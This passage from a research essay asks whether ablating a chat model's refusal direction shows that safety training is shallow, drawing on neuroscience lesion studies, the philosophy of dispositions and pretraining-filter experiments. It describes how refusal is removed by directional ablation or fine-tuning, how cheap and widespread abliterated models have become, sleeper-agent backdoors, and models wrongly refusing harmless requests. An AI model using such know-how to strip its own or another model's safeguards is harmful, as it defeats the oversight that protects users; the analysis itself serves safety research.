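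A strong refusal signal doesn't guarantee a refusal. Zhong and Li (2026) found in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* that, in two models, a signal for a compliant persona can prevent a refusal even after the model has computed that it should refuse.

### Is harm the right thing to consult?

Defenders of the gate reading can argue that OLMo 3, which has extensive moral knowledge, barely uses it when deciding whether to refuse. Reblitz-Richardson draws this conclusion about models whose refusals depend mainly on harm, and proposes training models so that their refusals draw on the moral content that already informs their judgements.

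Defenders of the decision reading can answer that harm is usually the relevant fact. A pharmacist who refuses to sell someone a lethal dose doesn't need to consider gratitude or promise-keeping. Moral disapproval would also be a poor guide to refusal. A model might judge that a user was wrong to lie to a friend, but it should still help the user write an apology. It should also refuse to tell a curious student how to make a nerve agent, even though the student may do nothing wrong by asking. On this view, it isn't a defect that refusal levels off while moral judgement keeps drawing on more content.

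This answer works only if the model detects harm well. The harmfulness signal, like the refusal signal, could come from a crude word filter, so we still need to know what determines it.

Some evidence suggests that the model takes context into account. In Zhao and colleagues' study, the harmless requests that models wrongly refused still looked harmless at the end of the request, whereas a filter for alarming words would probably have marked them as harmful. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* examined what influences the refusal signal when someone asks for a strategy for hugging a person. Features for sexual content and domination raised the signal, while features for friendly gestures and farewells lowered it. When the researchers strengthened a feature for scams, the model refused to explain how to get a client to pay for a service. A commenter cautioned that models may decide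 to refuse first and invent the reason afterwards, which makes the wording of a refusal weak evidence, but the features' effect on the refusal signal doesn't depend on that wording.

The same evidence is a problem for the decision reading. If a model refuses a request that its activations correctly mark as harmless, the refusal doesn't fully reflect the model's own assessment. In the jailbreaks that leave the harmfulness signal strong, the model complies with a request that its activations mark as harmful. Some newer training methods try to tie refusal more closely to the model's assessment of harm, which would be unnecessary if refusal already followed it.

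A stronger test would vary harm separately from other morally relevant facts. Researchers could write pairs of requests that threaten the same amount of harm but differ in whether the person affected has consented or whether the user has the authority to act. For example, a security test and a break-in can involve the same steps and differ only in whether the owner gave permission. If refusal changed with permission while the harmfulness signal stayed the same, refusal would have to depend on something other than harm. If both changed together, what researchers call harm would already include some of the moral content that refusal supposedly doesn't depend on.

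## What can damage to inhibition in the human brain tell us?

Injury or stimulation at one place in the brain can remove a person's restraint. A considerate person may become inconsiderate, but few people would conclude that the person's earlier values were superficial. By analogy, safety training need not be superficial just because a chat model stops refusing when someone erases one signal. The human evidence is useful because researchers could ask people for their judgements as well as observe their behaviour.

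### Accepting an offer while judging it unfair

The closest human parallel is a bargaining experiment in *Diminishing Reciprocal Fairness by Disrupting the Right Prefrontal Cortex* (Knoch, Pascual-Leone and colleagues, 2006). It used the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. A purely selfish responder would accept any offer above zero, but many people reject low offers, giving up money to punish the proposer.

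Earlier brain scans had shown that the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region near the front of the brain, is more active when people face unfair offers. The region might restrain the urge to reject these offers, in which case disrupting it should make people reject more. Or it might restrain the selfish urge to take the money, in which case disrupting it should make people accept more.

The researchers used magnetic pulses to temporarily reduce activity in the region. They targeted the right side in 19 people and the left side in 17, and gave 16 others a sham treatment. Each person then responded to 20 offers to split 20 Swiss francs. People accepted the lowest offer from a human partner, 4 francs, 44.7% of the time after pulses to the right side, 14.7% after pulses to the left side and 9.3% after the sham. Yet all three groups rated that offer as very unfair, and their ratings did not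 differ significantly. The disruption seemed to change what people did about unfairness but not their judgement of it, much as a model can comply with a request even when its activations represent the request as harmful.

When a computer generated the offers at random, there was nobody to punish, and the stimulation had no significant effect. This makes it unlikely that the stimulation just confused people or made them greedier in general.

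People in the other two groups took much longer to accept an unfair offer than a fair one, which suggests that they felt a conflict. After right-sided disruption, people accepted unfair offers almost as quickly as fair ones, although they still judged them unfair. So if a model without its refusal direction writes a defamatory article, its lack of reluctance is only weak evidence that it no longer represents the request as harmful.

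The experiment used small groups, and the difference between right-sided and left-sided stimulation was barely significant (P = 0.049). The participants also rated the offers after the game, and the effect of 15 minutes of stimulation lasts only seven or eight minutes once it stops. Any impairment to their sense of fairness might therefore have worn off before they gave their ratings.

A later experiment with weak electric current found a similar split. MindBlog's *Our sense of fairness changes with weak electric stimulation* (2013) quotes Ruff and colleagues, who found that stimulating the right lateral prefrontal cortex changed how far people complied with a norm, but not their beliefs about what the norm required or what sanctions to expect. The effect was particularly strong when compliance depended on the threat of sanctions. That complicates the analogy, because a person can obey a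 norm out of fear of punishment without valuing fairness.

Researchers also disagreed about what the region does. In *Empathy Moderates the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation*, Brüne, Scheele and colleagues (2012) describe two open hypotheses, one that it controls selfish motives by applying social norms and the other that it suppresses emotional reactions to unfairness. Knoch and colleagues' result favours the first, but the disagreement shows that researchers can find a clear effect on behaviour and still be unsure what a brain region does.

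### Does the brain have a brake?

A simpler form of restraint is cancelling an action that has already begun. *Stop-signal inhibition disrupted by damage to right inferior frontal gyrus in humans* (Aron, Fletcher and colleagues, 2003) tested this in 18 patients with damage to the right frontal lobe and 16 controls. Each person pressed a key as quickly as possible when an arrow appeared, but tried not to if they heard a beep, which came on a quarter of the trials.

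Nobody can directly time a key press that doesn't happen. The researchers therefore adjusted the delay between the arrow and the beep until each person managed to stop about half the time, and calculated

stopping time = median time to press the key − average delay before the beep

If someone usually presses the key after 500 milliseconds and can stop half the time when the beep comes at 300, stopping takes about 200 milliseconds.

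The patients took 239 milliseconds on average to stop and the controls 189. Patients with more damage to the right inferior frontal gyrus, a fold on the lower side of the frontal lobe, were slower to stop, with a correlation of 0.83. Correlations for four other frontal regions ranged from 0.30 to 0.53. The patients were also slower to press the key, but this slowness didn't correlate with damage to any of the regions. Aron and colleagues concluded that a discrete region carries out this kind of inhibition. Chambers, Bellgrove and colleagues supported this conclusion in *Executive "brake failure" following deactivation of human frontal lobe*, where they found that temporarily deactivating part of the same region with magnetic stimulation selectively impaired stopping.

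Others doubt that the region is a brake. Hampshire, Chamberlain and colleagues (2010), in *The role of the right inferior frontal gyrus*, kept the stop signal the same but changed what people had to do when it appeared. The region became active whether they had to cancel a movement or make one, so it may detect important cues of any kind. If so, damage to it would slow stopping by making people slower to notice the signal.

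Researchers also disagree about where in the brain inhibition is located. Swick, Ashley and Turken (2008), in *Left inferior frontal gyrus is critical for response inhibition*, found poorer inhibition in 12 patients with damage on the left side. *Causal Prefrontal Contributions to Stop-Signal Task Performance in Humans* (2021) notes that the few earlier lesion studies to use the stop-signal task had implicated different prefrontal regions. Aron and Poldrack (2006), in *Cortical and Subcortical Contributions to Stop Signal Response Inhibition*, studied another part of the system, the subthalamic nucleus, which lies deep in the brain and is well placed to suppress a movement.

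*Right inferior frontal cortex* (Aron, Robbins and Poldrack, 2014) defends the brake account against critics who thought that the region monitors for cues or that inhibition belongs to a wider network. But it also describes the region as working through one or more networks that connect it to the basal ganglia, a group of structures that includes the subthalamic nucleus. An inhibitory system can therefore be spread across the brain and still depend heavily on one part of it.

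*Right inferior frontal gyrus damage is associated with impaired initiation* (Choo, Matzke and colleagues, 2022) links damage in the right inferior frontal gyrus to trouble starting the process of inhibition, not to trouble carrying it out. A car will run a red light if the driver never presses a working brake pedal or if the brakes have failed. A model without its refusal direction may be more like the driver who never presses the pedal, since the later layers that turn the signal into a written refusal are still there.

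### Damage before and after learning

Adults with damage to certain parts of the prefrontal cortex often make poor decisions and behave badly towards other people. They can usually still state the relevant social and moral rules and solve social problems in a laboratory. This suggests that the damaged tissue helps people act on their knowledge of right and wrong but doesn't store that knowledge.

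People who suffer similar damage in infancy can also reason poorly about moral dilemmas, unlike patients injured as adults. Neurologists examined two young adults, a woman who had been hit by a vehicle at 15 months and a man who had had a brain tumour removed at three months. Both had grown up in stable homes and performed normally on tests of intellectual ability, but they lied, stole and showed no remorse. They reasoned about moral dilemmas mostly in terms of avoiding punishment, as a ten-year-old might. University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical* describes a later study with a similar result, in which one person with early damage thought it would be fine to lie on a résumé or harm an annoying boss.

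Such cases are rare, and two people can't establish a general rule. But they suggest that children may need the damaged region to acquire moral knowledge, whereas adults need it mainly to act on that knowledge. Erasing the refusal direction from a finished model is like studying only patients injured as adults. This can show what the signal does now, but not whether the model would have learned the same things about harm if the signal had been missing throughout its training.

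### Compact decision signals in monkeys

According to the decision reading, a complicated judgement can end in one compact signal. Experiments on monkeys provide evidence of such signals in brains, and show how hard it is to find out what a signal does.

Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990), in *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*, trained monkeys to watch a cloud of moving dots and report its direction by looking at one of two lights. Only some of the dots moved together, and the researchers made the task harder by reducing the share that did. They studied the middle temporal area, or MT, where most neurons respond best to movement in a particular direction.

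After a small chemical lesion in MT, the monkeys needed three to eight times as many dots moving together to judge the direction reliably. The lesion affected only the opposite half of the visual field. One monkey also judged the orientation of still patterns, and the lesion left that ability intact. With practice, that monkey recovered within a week. Another monkey, which had lost all of MT on one side, improved but never fully recovered.

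The researchers pointed out that the lesions didn't show what MT contributed. It might only have supplied a general background drive to another area that carried the important signals. So they recorded from 60 neurons during the task, and found that 76% had a sensitivity within a factor of two of the monkey's own. The neurons therefore carried enough information to account for the monkeys' performance.

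Finally, they used a weak current to stimulate small groups of neurons that responded most strongly to motion in the same direction. The current had a significant effect at 30 of the 62 sites they tested in three monkeys. At 29 of those 30, the monkey chose that direction more often. At one site, the current had the same effect as making another 20.1% of the dots move that way.

Lesioning and stimulating brain area MT together resemble the tests that remove a model's refusal direction and steer the model with it. But MT seems to supply evidence about motion, and Newsome and colleagues left open how the brain turns that evidence into a decision. Changing an input to a decision can change the decision, so steering a model into refusal doesn't show that the direction is where the model decides.

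Signals closer to the decision may be simpler. Ganguli, Bisley and colleagues (2008), in *One-dimensional dynamics of attention and decision making in LIP*, studied the lateral intraparietal area, or LIP, which helps to control where a monkey looks. In their model, slow changes in the area's activity all follow a single pattern, which is proportional to how active each neuron is spontaneously. Roughly,

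activity of neuron i at time t ≈ s(t) × spontaneous activity of neuron i

If three neurons fire spontaneously at 2, 5 and 10 spikes a second, then at *s* = 3 they fire at about 6, 15 and 30. One number, *s*, describes the whole group. The researchers found evidence for this pattern in an attention task and in a very different perceptual decision task. Monsalve-Mercado and Miller's *The geometry of the neural state space of decisions* instead found that activity during single decisions lies on a two-dimensional surface, and that reaction time varies along one of its dimensions. As with refusal, the number of dimensions can depend on the data and the method. A signal with one or two dimensions is compatible with a decision that weighs a stream of noisy evidence.

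A compact signal can also track a decision without causing it. In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) recorded from the brain areas LIP and MT and temporarily inactivated each. LIP activity closely resembled the forming decision but didn't appear to be critical for it. UT Austin's *Dr. Alex Huk publishes in Nature* suggests that such signals may reflect secondary processes.

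*Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* gives a reason to be cautious about that result too. Inactivating parietal cortex did bias monkeys' decisions, but the bias faded while the inactivation continued, apparently because the rest of the brain compensated. A lesion that has no effect may therefore have hit a part that the brain normally uses but can replace.

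The causal evidence for the refusal direction is stronger than this, since both removing and adding it have large effects on behaviour.

### What a lesion can and cannot establish

If removing a part stops a behaviour, the behaviour depended on that part under those conditions. The part may have produced the behaviour, carried a signal for it or supported another part that the behaviour needed. Neuroscientists use several further tests to distinguish these possibilities.

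Knoch and colleagues found a single dissociation, meaning that the disruption affected one task (rejecting unfair offers) but not another (judging fairness). The two tasks might depend on different parts of the brain, or judging fairness might be easier than turning down money, so that a mild disturbance affects only the harder task. To rule out the second explanation, researchers look for a double dissociation, in which damage at one place impairs task A but not task B, and damage at another impairs B but not A.

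A double dissociation is evidence that two functions are at least partly separate. But we shouldn't expect a double dissociation if one function feeds into the other, as it does on the decision reading.

| How judgement and restraint are related | Effect of disrupting the judgement | Effect of disrupting the restraint |
|---|---|---|
| The judgement feeds the restraint | Both change | Only the behaviour changes |
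| They are separate | Only the judgement changes | Only the behaviour changes |

Disrupting the restraint has the same effect in both rows, so neither Knoch and colleagues' experiment nor erasing the refusal direction can distinguish them. Disrupting the judgement is more informative. In chat models, changing the harmfulness signal changed both the stated judgement and refusal, which fits the first row.

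A lesion can also affect distant parts of the brain. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* reviews experiments in which researchers inactivated the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) in one hemisphere and activity changed in connected regions of both hemispheres. A behaviour might therefore fail because of a change outside the damaged area. The same problem arises in a transformer, because every later layer receives the edited residual stream. However, researchers can measure all the resulting changes in a model, which they can't do in a brain.

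Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested these methods on a system that engineers understand completely. They simulated the chip from an early Atari games console, removed its transistors one at a time, and checked whether the chip could still start *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the rest were necessary for only one game.

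These transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, which the games use differently, but a researcher who knew nothing about computers might call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording therefore call the lesion result "grossly misleading". They add that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had performed only one operation at a time.

Their warning applies to the argument that refusal must be a separate module because removing it leaves other abilities intact. Removing a transistor can stop *Donkey Kong* and leave the other two games intact, but a test on three games is weak evidence that the transistor is specialised. The evidence that the refusal direction is a refusal signal is stronger, because researchers have tested edited chat models on a wider range of tasks. But tests of mathematics and general knowledge aren't enough, because the direction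 could also serve some function they don't cover, as the damage to Llama 3.1's moral judgement suggests.

### Where the analogy breaks down

People rarely judge someone's values from one behaviour. If a considerate man becomes callous after a brain injury, his family can remember years of promises he kept and favours he did when nobody was watching. Because of that history, they don't conclude that his values were superficial, and the injury adds nothing to that evidence. A chat model also has a record of other behaviour, but much of it comes from the same post-training whose depth is in question. For example, a model may have learned to speak warmly about honesty in the same training that taught it to refuse.

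Brain damage is also rarely as selective as directional ablation. The patients in Aron and colleagues' study had suffered haemorrhages, aneurysms or tumour surgery, and their injuries often extended over several regions. Magnetic stimulation is more precise, but people still rejected more than half of the lowest human offers after right-sided disruption, whereas erasing the refusal direction stopped all of OLMo 3's refusals. A defender of the gate reading can reasonably say that human restraint seems to have more support from the rest of the brain than refusal has from the rest of the model, and that this is part of what people mean by depth.

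This difference is not consistent across models, since Llama 3.1 kept about half of its refusals. The comparison also depends on how strong the intervention is. Magnetic stimulation weakens activity in a region for a few minutes, whereas ablation removes a signal completely at every layer. It would be fairer to weaken the refusal signal gradually and measure how quickly refusals disappear.

People can lose restraint and keep the judgement behind it, so the analogy still shows that we can't infer shallow values from easy removal. It provides no evidence that a model has such a judgement. As with the keyword and weighing models, losing restraint barely changes the probability that the values are deep. That probability is already high for most people, given everything else they have done, but researchers have to establish it by other means for a chat model.

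## Does removing the direction show more than access to the weights already implies?

Anyone who has a chat model's weights can permanently change any number in it. One could therefore argue that removing refusal shows how much power the weights give, but little about how deep safety training goes.

Researchers already knew in 2023 that refusal was easy to undo. In the forum post that first announced their finding, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that earlier work had cheaply undone safety training by fine-tuning models on harmful examples. Qi and colleagues later did this in six training steps. The post adds that the base version of every chat model in the study was public, so anyone who wanted a model without safety training could start from one. If access to the weights guarantees that someone can remove refusal, removal will succeed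 whether safety training is deep or shallow, so its success is not evidence for either.

In this form the argument proves too much, because it applies to every property of a model. Someone with the weights and enough data and computing power could retrain the whole network and remove its command of English along with its refusals. But access to the weights doesn't make every property easy to remove. The effort needed to remove refusal could still be evidence about how deep safety training goes, if we knew how much effort it takes to remove other properties in the same way.

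### The dispute under the original post

Commenters under the post asked how the method compared with fine-tuning. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, accepted that removing refusal was a real task but didn't see how the method usefully improved on existing ones. Shah was mainly concerned with interpretability, the study of how networks work internally. A method that did nothing useful gave Shah no more reason to believe that interpretability researchers understood their models. Another commenter doubted that anyone who compared all the ways to remove refusal, including carefully tuned fine-tuning, would choose this one.

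Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, replied that the method was appealing mainly because it was quick and easy, even on a model with 70 billion parameters. Nanda thought it might be the better choice for people with little memory or computing power, and considered it a partial success even if it was slightly worse than fine-tuning.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* puts the cost of removing the direction from a 70-billion-parameter model at under $5 of computing. Nobody in the discussion produced a side-by-side comparison with fine-tuning, and one participant wanted more benchmarking before claiming with much confidence that removing the direction was cheaper. If fine-tuning takes only a few steps, the price of computing can't matter much. The larger saving is probably in effort, because the user doesn't have to collect examples of harmful answers or get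 a training run to work.

Nanda had expected little demand for removing the refusal direction, because anyone who really wanted a model without refusals could already fine-tune one. But when Nanda returned to the discussion, more than 2,000 published models had names that referred to the technique. Nanda didn't know why people preferred it to fine-tuning, but took its popularity as a sign that it was better in some respect. In a later review of the post, Nanda put the number at about 5,000, noted that three of these models had more than 100,000 downloads each, and wrote of the original expectation, "I was wrong on that one". Nanda guessed that the technique spread because it was easier and cheaper, and because other people had written good software and tutorials for it.

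### A threat, a mechanism or a measure of depth?

The method's popularity is evidence that it is convenient. The importance of the result depends on whether we take it to show a new threat, a new fact about how refusal works, or a fact about how deep safety training goes. The objection about access to the weights affects each of these claims differently.

Removing the direction adds little to the threat that access to the weights already poses. Arditi and colleagues wrote that their method did not substantially change the risks of releasing a model's weights, and Nanda did not abandon that view in a later review. Nanda thinks models without refusals would have been available anyway, because one person who fine-tunes a model can share it with everyone else. The method probably let more people make such a model themselves, though it mostly made an already possible task more convenient.

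Removing the direction shows something about how refusal works that access to the weights doesn't imply. Fine-tuning can adjust billions of weights at once, and its success doesn't show which changes mattered or whether requests about fraud and requests about weapons produce a common signal. Having the weights also doesn't guarantee that such a signal exists or that researchers can find it. In 2023, Rimsky and colleagues derived a refusal direction from a model's answers to multiple-choice questions. Steering with it changed the model's multiple-choice answers but did not effectively stop refusals in open-ended replies.

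Leung (2026), in *Does a single direction mediate refusal?*, repeated the original experiment on a chat model with 1.5 billion parameters. Removing the refusal direction made the model refuse fewer harmful requests, including ones not used to find the direction, but removing a random direction of matched size did not. Both edits require the same access to the model, so access can't explain why only one reduced refusals. This was a small personal reproduction, but its results agree with the tests of random directions in larger models.

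Nanda did not expect the paper to be a big deal because directions for concepts were already familiar. But the experiment showed something specific about refusal that fine-tuning had not.

The claim about depth is harder to defend. Access to the weights doesn't refute it, but its supporters need to show that refusal is unusually easy to remove, and they can't show that by removing refusal alone. There is also some reason to doubt that behaviours controlled by one direction tend to be easy to undo in other ways. The forum post cites work by Anthropic suggesting that one direction also mediates the behaviour of sleeper agents, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave when a particular trigger appears. Anthropic's earlier experiments found that this behaviour could survive standard safety training. If both findings hold, a behaviour can depend on one direction and still be hard to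 train away.

### The missing control

Studies of the refusal direction usually check that a model keeps its other abilities after the edit. They rarely try to remove those abilities with the same kind of edit, though an argument about depth needs that test. The strength of the argument depends on a likelihood ratio like the one for the keyword and weighing models. The denominator is the probability that something deep would be easy to remove, and only experiments on things that aren't superficial can estimate it.

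Suppose researchers chose ten abilities that a model had needed much of its pretraining to learn, and tried to remove each by erasing one direction. If they succeeded with nine, the likelihood ratio in favor of shallowness could be no higher than 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1, and removing refusal this way would be almost no evidence that it is shallow. If they succeeded with only one, the ratio could be as high as 10. The researchers would have to choose the abilities before trying the edit, so that they couldn't select ones that gave the answer they wanted.

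Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) provide part of this control in *Value Entanglement*, although their purpose was to test whether language models confuse different kinds of goodness. They calculated a morality direction by comparing a model's activations on 48 descriptions of good actions and 48 descriptions of bad ones. They did the same for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and for expensive and cheap objects. Then they edited the activations along each direction while the model rated sentences, and compared its ratings with human ratings or real prices.

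Ordinary ablation did not give reliable results, so the researchers subtracted the component along the direction twice:

x' = x − 2r(r·x)

This flips the sign of the component instead of setting it to zero. In the earlier two-number example, the activation (9, 2) becomes (0.6, −9.2), and its component along *r* goes from 7 to −7. A morally good action would then look bad along that direction, and a bad one would look good.

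In Qwen 2.5 7B, flipping the morality direction lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and human ones from 0.92 to 0.68. Editing the grammar direction similarly reduced the model's agreement with people about which sentences were grammatical, though few people would call a language model's grasp of grammar superficial. However, rating sentences is only one use of that grasp, and a model could get worse at it and still write grammatically.

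Flipping the morality direction also made Qwen's grammar ratings more accurate. Before the edit, Qwen rated the grammar of a correct sentence about abandoning one's children at −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10, and that of a sentence about paying for clean water projects at 9.29. The edit also raised the correlation between the model's price ratings and real prices from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Ratings unrelated to value, such as the sizes of animals, showed no consistent change. So even if an edit weakens a model's moral judgement while preserving or improving its other abilities, that doesn't show the moral judgement was superficial.

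Cho and colleagues also found that moral and grammatical value overlapped in the base versions of three models, so post-training doesn't seem to have added the models' representation of morality. An edit along a single direction can damage a judgement that rests on what a model learned in pretraining.

This does not show that moral judgement is as easy to remove as refusal. Erasing the refusal direction once can stop all of a model's refusals, but the moral ratings still agreed substantially with human ones after Cho and colleagues reversed the moral signal. If the ratings had depended only on that signal, reversing it should have turned good ratings into bad ones. But they edited one layer at a time, so later layers could have restored some of the lost information, whereas the refusal experiments blocked the refusal direction at every layer. A fair comparison would use the same edit on both.

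Removing super weights and damaging Llama 3.1's moral judgement aren't close comparisons to removing refusal, because the first edit isn't selective and the second had only a partial effect. Refusal may turn out to be unusually easy to remove without side effects, which would support the claim that it is separable, but the comparison so far covers too few abilities to say how unusual it is.

### What the same access does not make cheap

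Access to the weights doesn't help much when the model never learned what an attacker wants from it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by removing text about potentially dangerous areas of biology from the pretraining data, then training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the rest. The stricter version of their filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which removed about 8% of the documents. The other version passed those documents to a classifier for review.

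The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on questions about the removed subject, and about as well on general knowledge and common sense. The questions about the removed subject were a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, since their answers were relatively harmless. The researchers then attacked the filtered models, as well as models protected by circuit breaking, a form of post-training that scrambles a model's activations when it processes text on a forbidden subject.

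| Attack | Circuit breaking | Filtered pretraining data |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on text about the removed subject | Gave way much sooner | Substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text | Soon stopped working | No change |
| Putting a passage with the answer in the prompt | Resisted | Model used the passage |
| Fine-tuning and a passage together | Failed | Failed |

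These results refute the strongest version of the deflationary argument. An attacker had full access to both kinds of model and could use the same training methods on them, but the filtered models resisted for more than ten times as long as those with post-training safeguards. How easily someone can undo a safeguard therefore depends on how it changed the model as well as on whether they have the weights.

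Removing refusal from a chat model can take as little as the 8 kilobytes in the earlier example because the model already contains the answers, and the edit only has to stop the model from suppressing them. If the model never learned the relevant facts, the attacker has to supply them, either by training the model on them or by putting them in the prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues think finding this material may be a bigger obstacle than paying for the computing. Each of their longest attacks took about 17 hours on two specialised processors, and someone who can run 100 training steps can probably run thousands. But creating the attack dataset and its related tests had cost more than $200,000, even though the content was relatively harmless. The filtered models could still understand a passage on the subject when given one, so they mainly lacked the facts rather than the ability to use them.

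Later work suggests that filtering becomes more effective in larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. For their largest models, filtering multiplied the compute needed to reach a given level in medicine by 7,000. They could still align the filtered models on medical topics. A model can apparently learn how it should respond to a subject without knowing much about it, so the depth of its knowledge is a separate question from the depth of its training to respond.

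Refusal is much easier to undo than filtering, but this doesn't show that refusal is superficial. Removing refusal takes something out of a network, which is generally easier than putting in the knowledge that filtering left out. Removing refusal should be compared with removing some other response or judgement, as Cho and colleagues did, and restoring missing knowledge should be compared with teaching a model to refuse with good judgement when it has never learned to do so.

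The filtering experiments support one claim of the gate reading, that refusal training leaves a model's dangerous knowledge in place. This is also consistent with the decision reading, since a doctor who decides not to reveal a patient's diagnosis still knows it.

Filtering also works less well on behaviour than on knowledge. Two other groups removed toxic and other harmful text from pretraining data, then gave safety training to the models trained on the rest. These models were sometimes easier to manipulate with prompts than models trained on unfiltered text. O'Brien and colleagues tested one group's models further and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning either.

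They suggest this is because knowledge requires more information than propensities (tendencies to behave in a certain way). Precise scientific facts appear in a small share of documents, and a model that never sees those documents can't easily work them out. Being rude or trying to help with a harmful request doesn't require such precise knowledge. A model can pick up these tendencies from many sources, and a little training can bring them back.

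If this is right, refusal may be easy to undo because it is a propensity, not because developers added it late or trained it too little. Even a propensity rooted in pretraining might be easy to reverse. This is speculation, and the two groups worked with models of under two billion parameters. Researchers could test it by trying to remove propensities that nobody describes as a thin safety layer, such as a chat model's tendency to reply in the language of the question, and comparing how difficult this is with how difficult it is to remove refusal.

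## Does a model with refusal removed show its true dispositions?

A disposition is what something would do under given conditions, whether or not those conditions ever arise, so a glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. A chat model without its refusal direction may write something that the original would have declined to write. Anyone can observe this behaviour, but it is harder to tell whether it reveals a disposition of the original model or one that the edit created.

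### Three hypotheses

Removing refusal could reveal some of the original model's dispositions, if refusal was all that kept them from showing in its behaviour. It could also damage other functions that depend on the same direction, or produce a different system that works well but has dispositions of its own.

| Hypothesis | Prediction for tasks that the original never refuses | Evidence that would support it |
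|---|---|---|
| Unmasking | Little or no change | Other ways of getting past refusal bring out the same behaviour |
| Damage | Less accurate or more erratic results | Abilities unrelated to refusal get worse |
| A different system | Consistent shifts, with abilities intact | The shifts depend on which model someone edits, and how |

All three can be partly true of the same edit. Llama 3.1, for example, became more compliant but also judged moral scenarios less accurately.

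### Is refusal a mask?

Philosophers have long debated how something can have a disposition that it doesn't show. The simplest account of dispositions is a conditional:

x is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if x would do M if C occurred

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) explains two kinds of counterexample, one published by C. B. Martin in 1994 and the other described by Mark Johnston (1992) and Alexander Bird (1998). Handfield and Bird, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, illustrate both with a fire in a fireplace that would burn the house down if it got too hot. Suppose the owners install a heat detector that sets off a sprinkler. If the fire gets too hot, the sprinkler puts it out, so the fire loses its power to destroy the house before it can do so. Martin called this a fink. Suppose instead that the detector drops steel plates around the fireplace.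 The fire burns as fiercely as before, but it can't spread. Johnston called this a mask, and Bird an antidote. In both cases the fire is disposed to burn the house down, yet the house would survive if the fire got too hot.

Refusal seems to mask a model's disposition to give harmful answers rather than remove it, because the knowledge behind those answers stays in place. On this view, the chat model already had that disposition before refusal was removed.

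Refusal is part of the model, unlike the steel plates, which are separate from the fire. Handfield and Bird argue that this difference is decisive, because a lasting mask inside an object removes the disposition rather than hiding it. If a lactose-intolerant man takes the enzyme he lacks with his milk, he feels fine but is still lactose intolerant. A man whose body makes the enzyme isn't lactose intolerant, even though the same enzyme prevents the same symptoms.

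By this standard, a separate filter that blocks a model's harmful replies is a mask, but refusal learned in training is one of the model's dispositions, because it is in the model's own weights and lasts as long as they do. The chat model is therefore disposed to refuse harmful requests, not to answer them.

Someone could reply that the disposition to answer belongs to the rest of the network. Handfield and Bird allow that a part can have a disposition that the whole lacks. A large enough pile of uranium is disposed to melt down, even if the system made up of the pile, its control rods and a reliable safety mechanism is not. But then we need a reason to think that one part shows what the whole is really like, which they call the privileging problem. Anyone who says the edited model is the true one has to explain why the refusal signal doesn't count as part of the model.

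Refusal and much of the tendency to do what users ask were both added late in training. Training on the LIMA examples, for instance, made Llama 2's answers to harmful questions more harmful. So if being added late is a possible reason not to count refusal among a model's true dispositions, it is also a reason not to count ready compliance.

A mask inside an object may also be temporary. Handfield and Bird discuss Michael Fara's example of someone who gets a stomach ache from lemons but drinks milk before eating them. Fara holds that this person is still disposed to get a stomach ache while the milk is working, but would lose that disposition after an operation with a permanent effect. A system prompt is like the milk because it affects only one conversation. A persona can be temporary too, and Zhong and Li found that refusal depends on the persona a model has adopted. A model that complies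 in one role and refuses in another is disposed to refuse only under certain conditions, and most dispositions are conditional in this way.

Other philosophers would defend the simple conditional. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen hold that a glass in protective packaging is not disposed to break when struck, but is disposed to break when struck without the packaging. Likewise, a chat model is disposed to refuse harmful requests, and also to answer them if someone has removed its refusal direction. Both statements are true, and neither describes a truer self than the other. The remaining question, how much else changes when someone removes the direction, is empirical.

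### A task with nothing to refuse

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues reported a preliminary finding, based on example conversations with one model, that removing the direction left the model's chat personality unchanged. In the same examples, however, the edited model gave incoherent answers to questions about its own refusals, which is a sign of a side effect.

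Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, looked for side effects in a task unrelated to refusal. Each model played the research director of an investment fund and predicted whether each of 60 stocks on the Warsaw exchange would rise or fall over the coming week. All the models received the same evidence, saved in advance, which consisted of reports from four AI analysts and the transcript of a debate between AI experts. Each model also rated its confidence from 0 to 1 and wrote a "confession", a sentence arguing against its own decision.

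Weekly stock movements are close to random. None of the models could predict them with any skill, so a consistent difference between models would reflect their inclinations.

Fafuła compared the official versions of Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B with versions from which a third party had removed refusal. Each of the four models made 5,400 predictions, five for every stock in each of 18 weeks. The official versions never refused.

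| Change after removing refusal | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that the stock would rise | +12.2 percentage points | +7.4 percentage points |
| Average confidence | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Length of the confession | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Words of doubt per 100 words of confession | 3.68 → 2.73 | 3.46 → 1.29 |

The edited models were more optimistic both in weeks when the market rose and in weeks when it fell, so a rising market can't explain the difference. Fafuła registered the prediction about optimism before collecting the data, which makes the optimism result the most reliable of these. The analysis of words of doubt was exploratory, and Fafuła settled on the word list only after the run.

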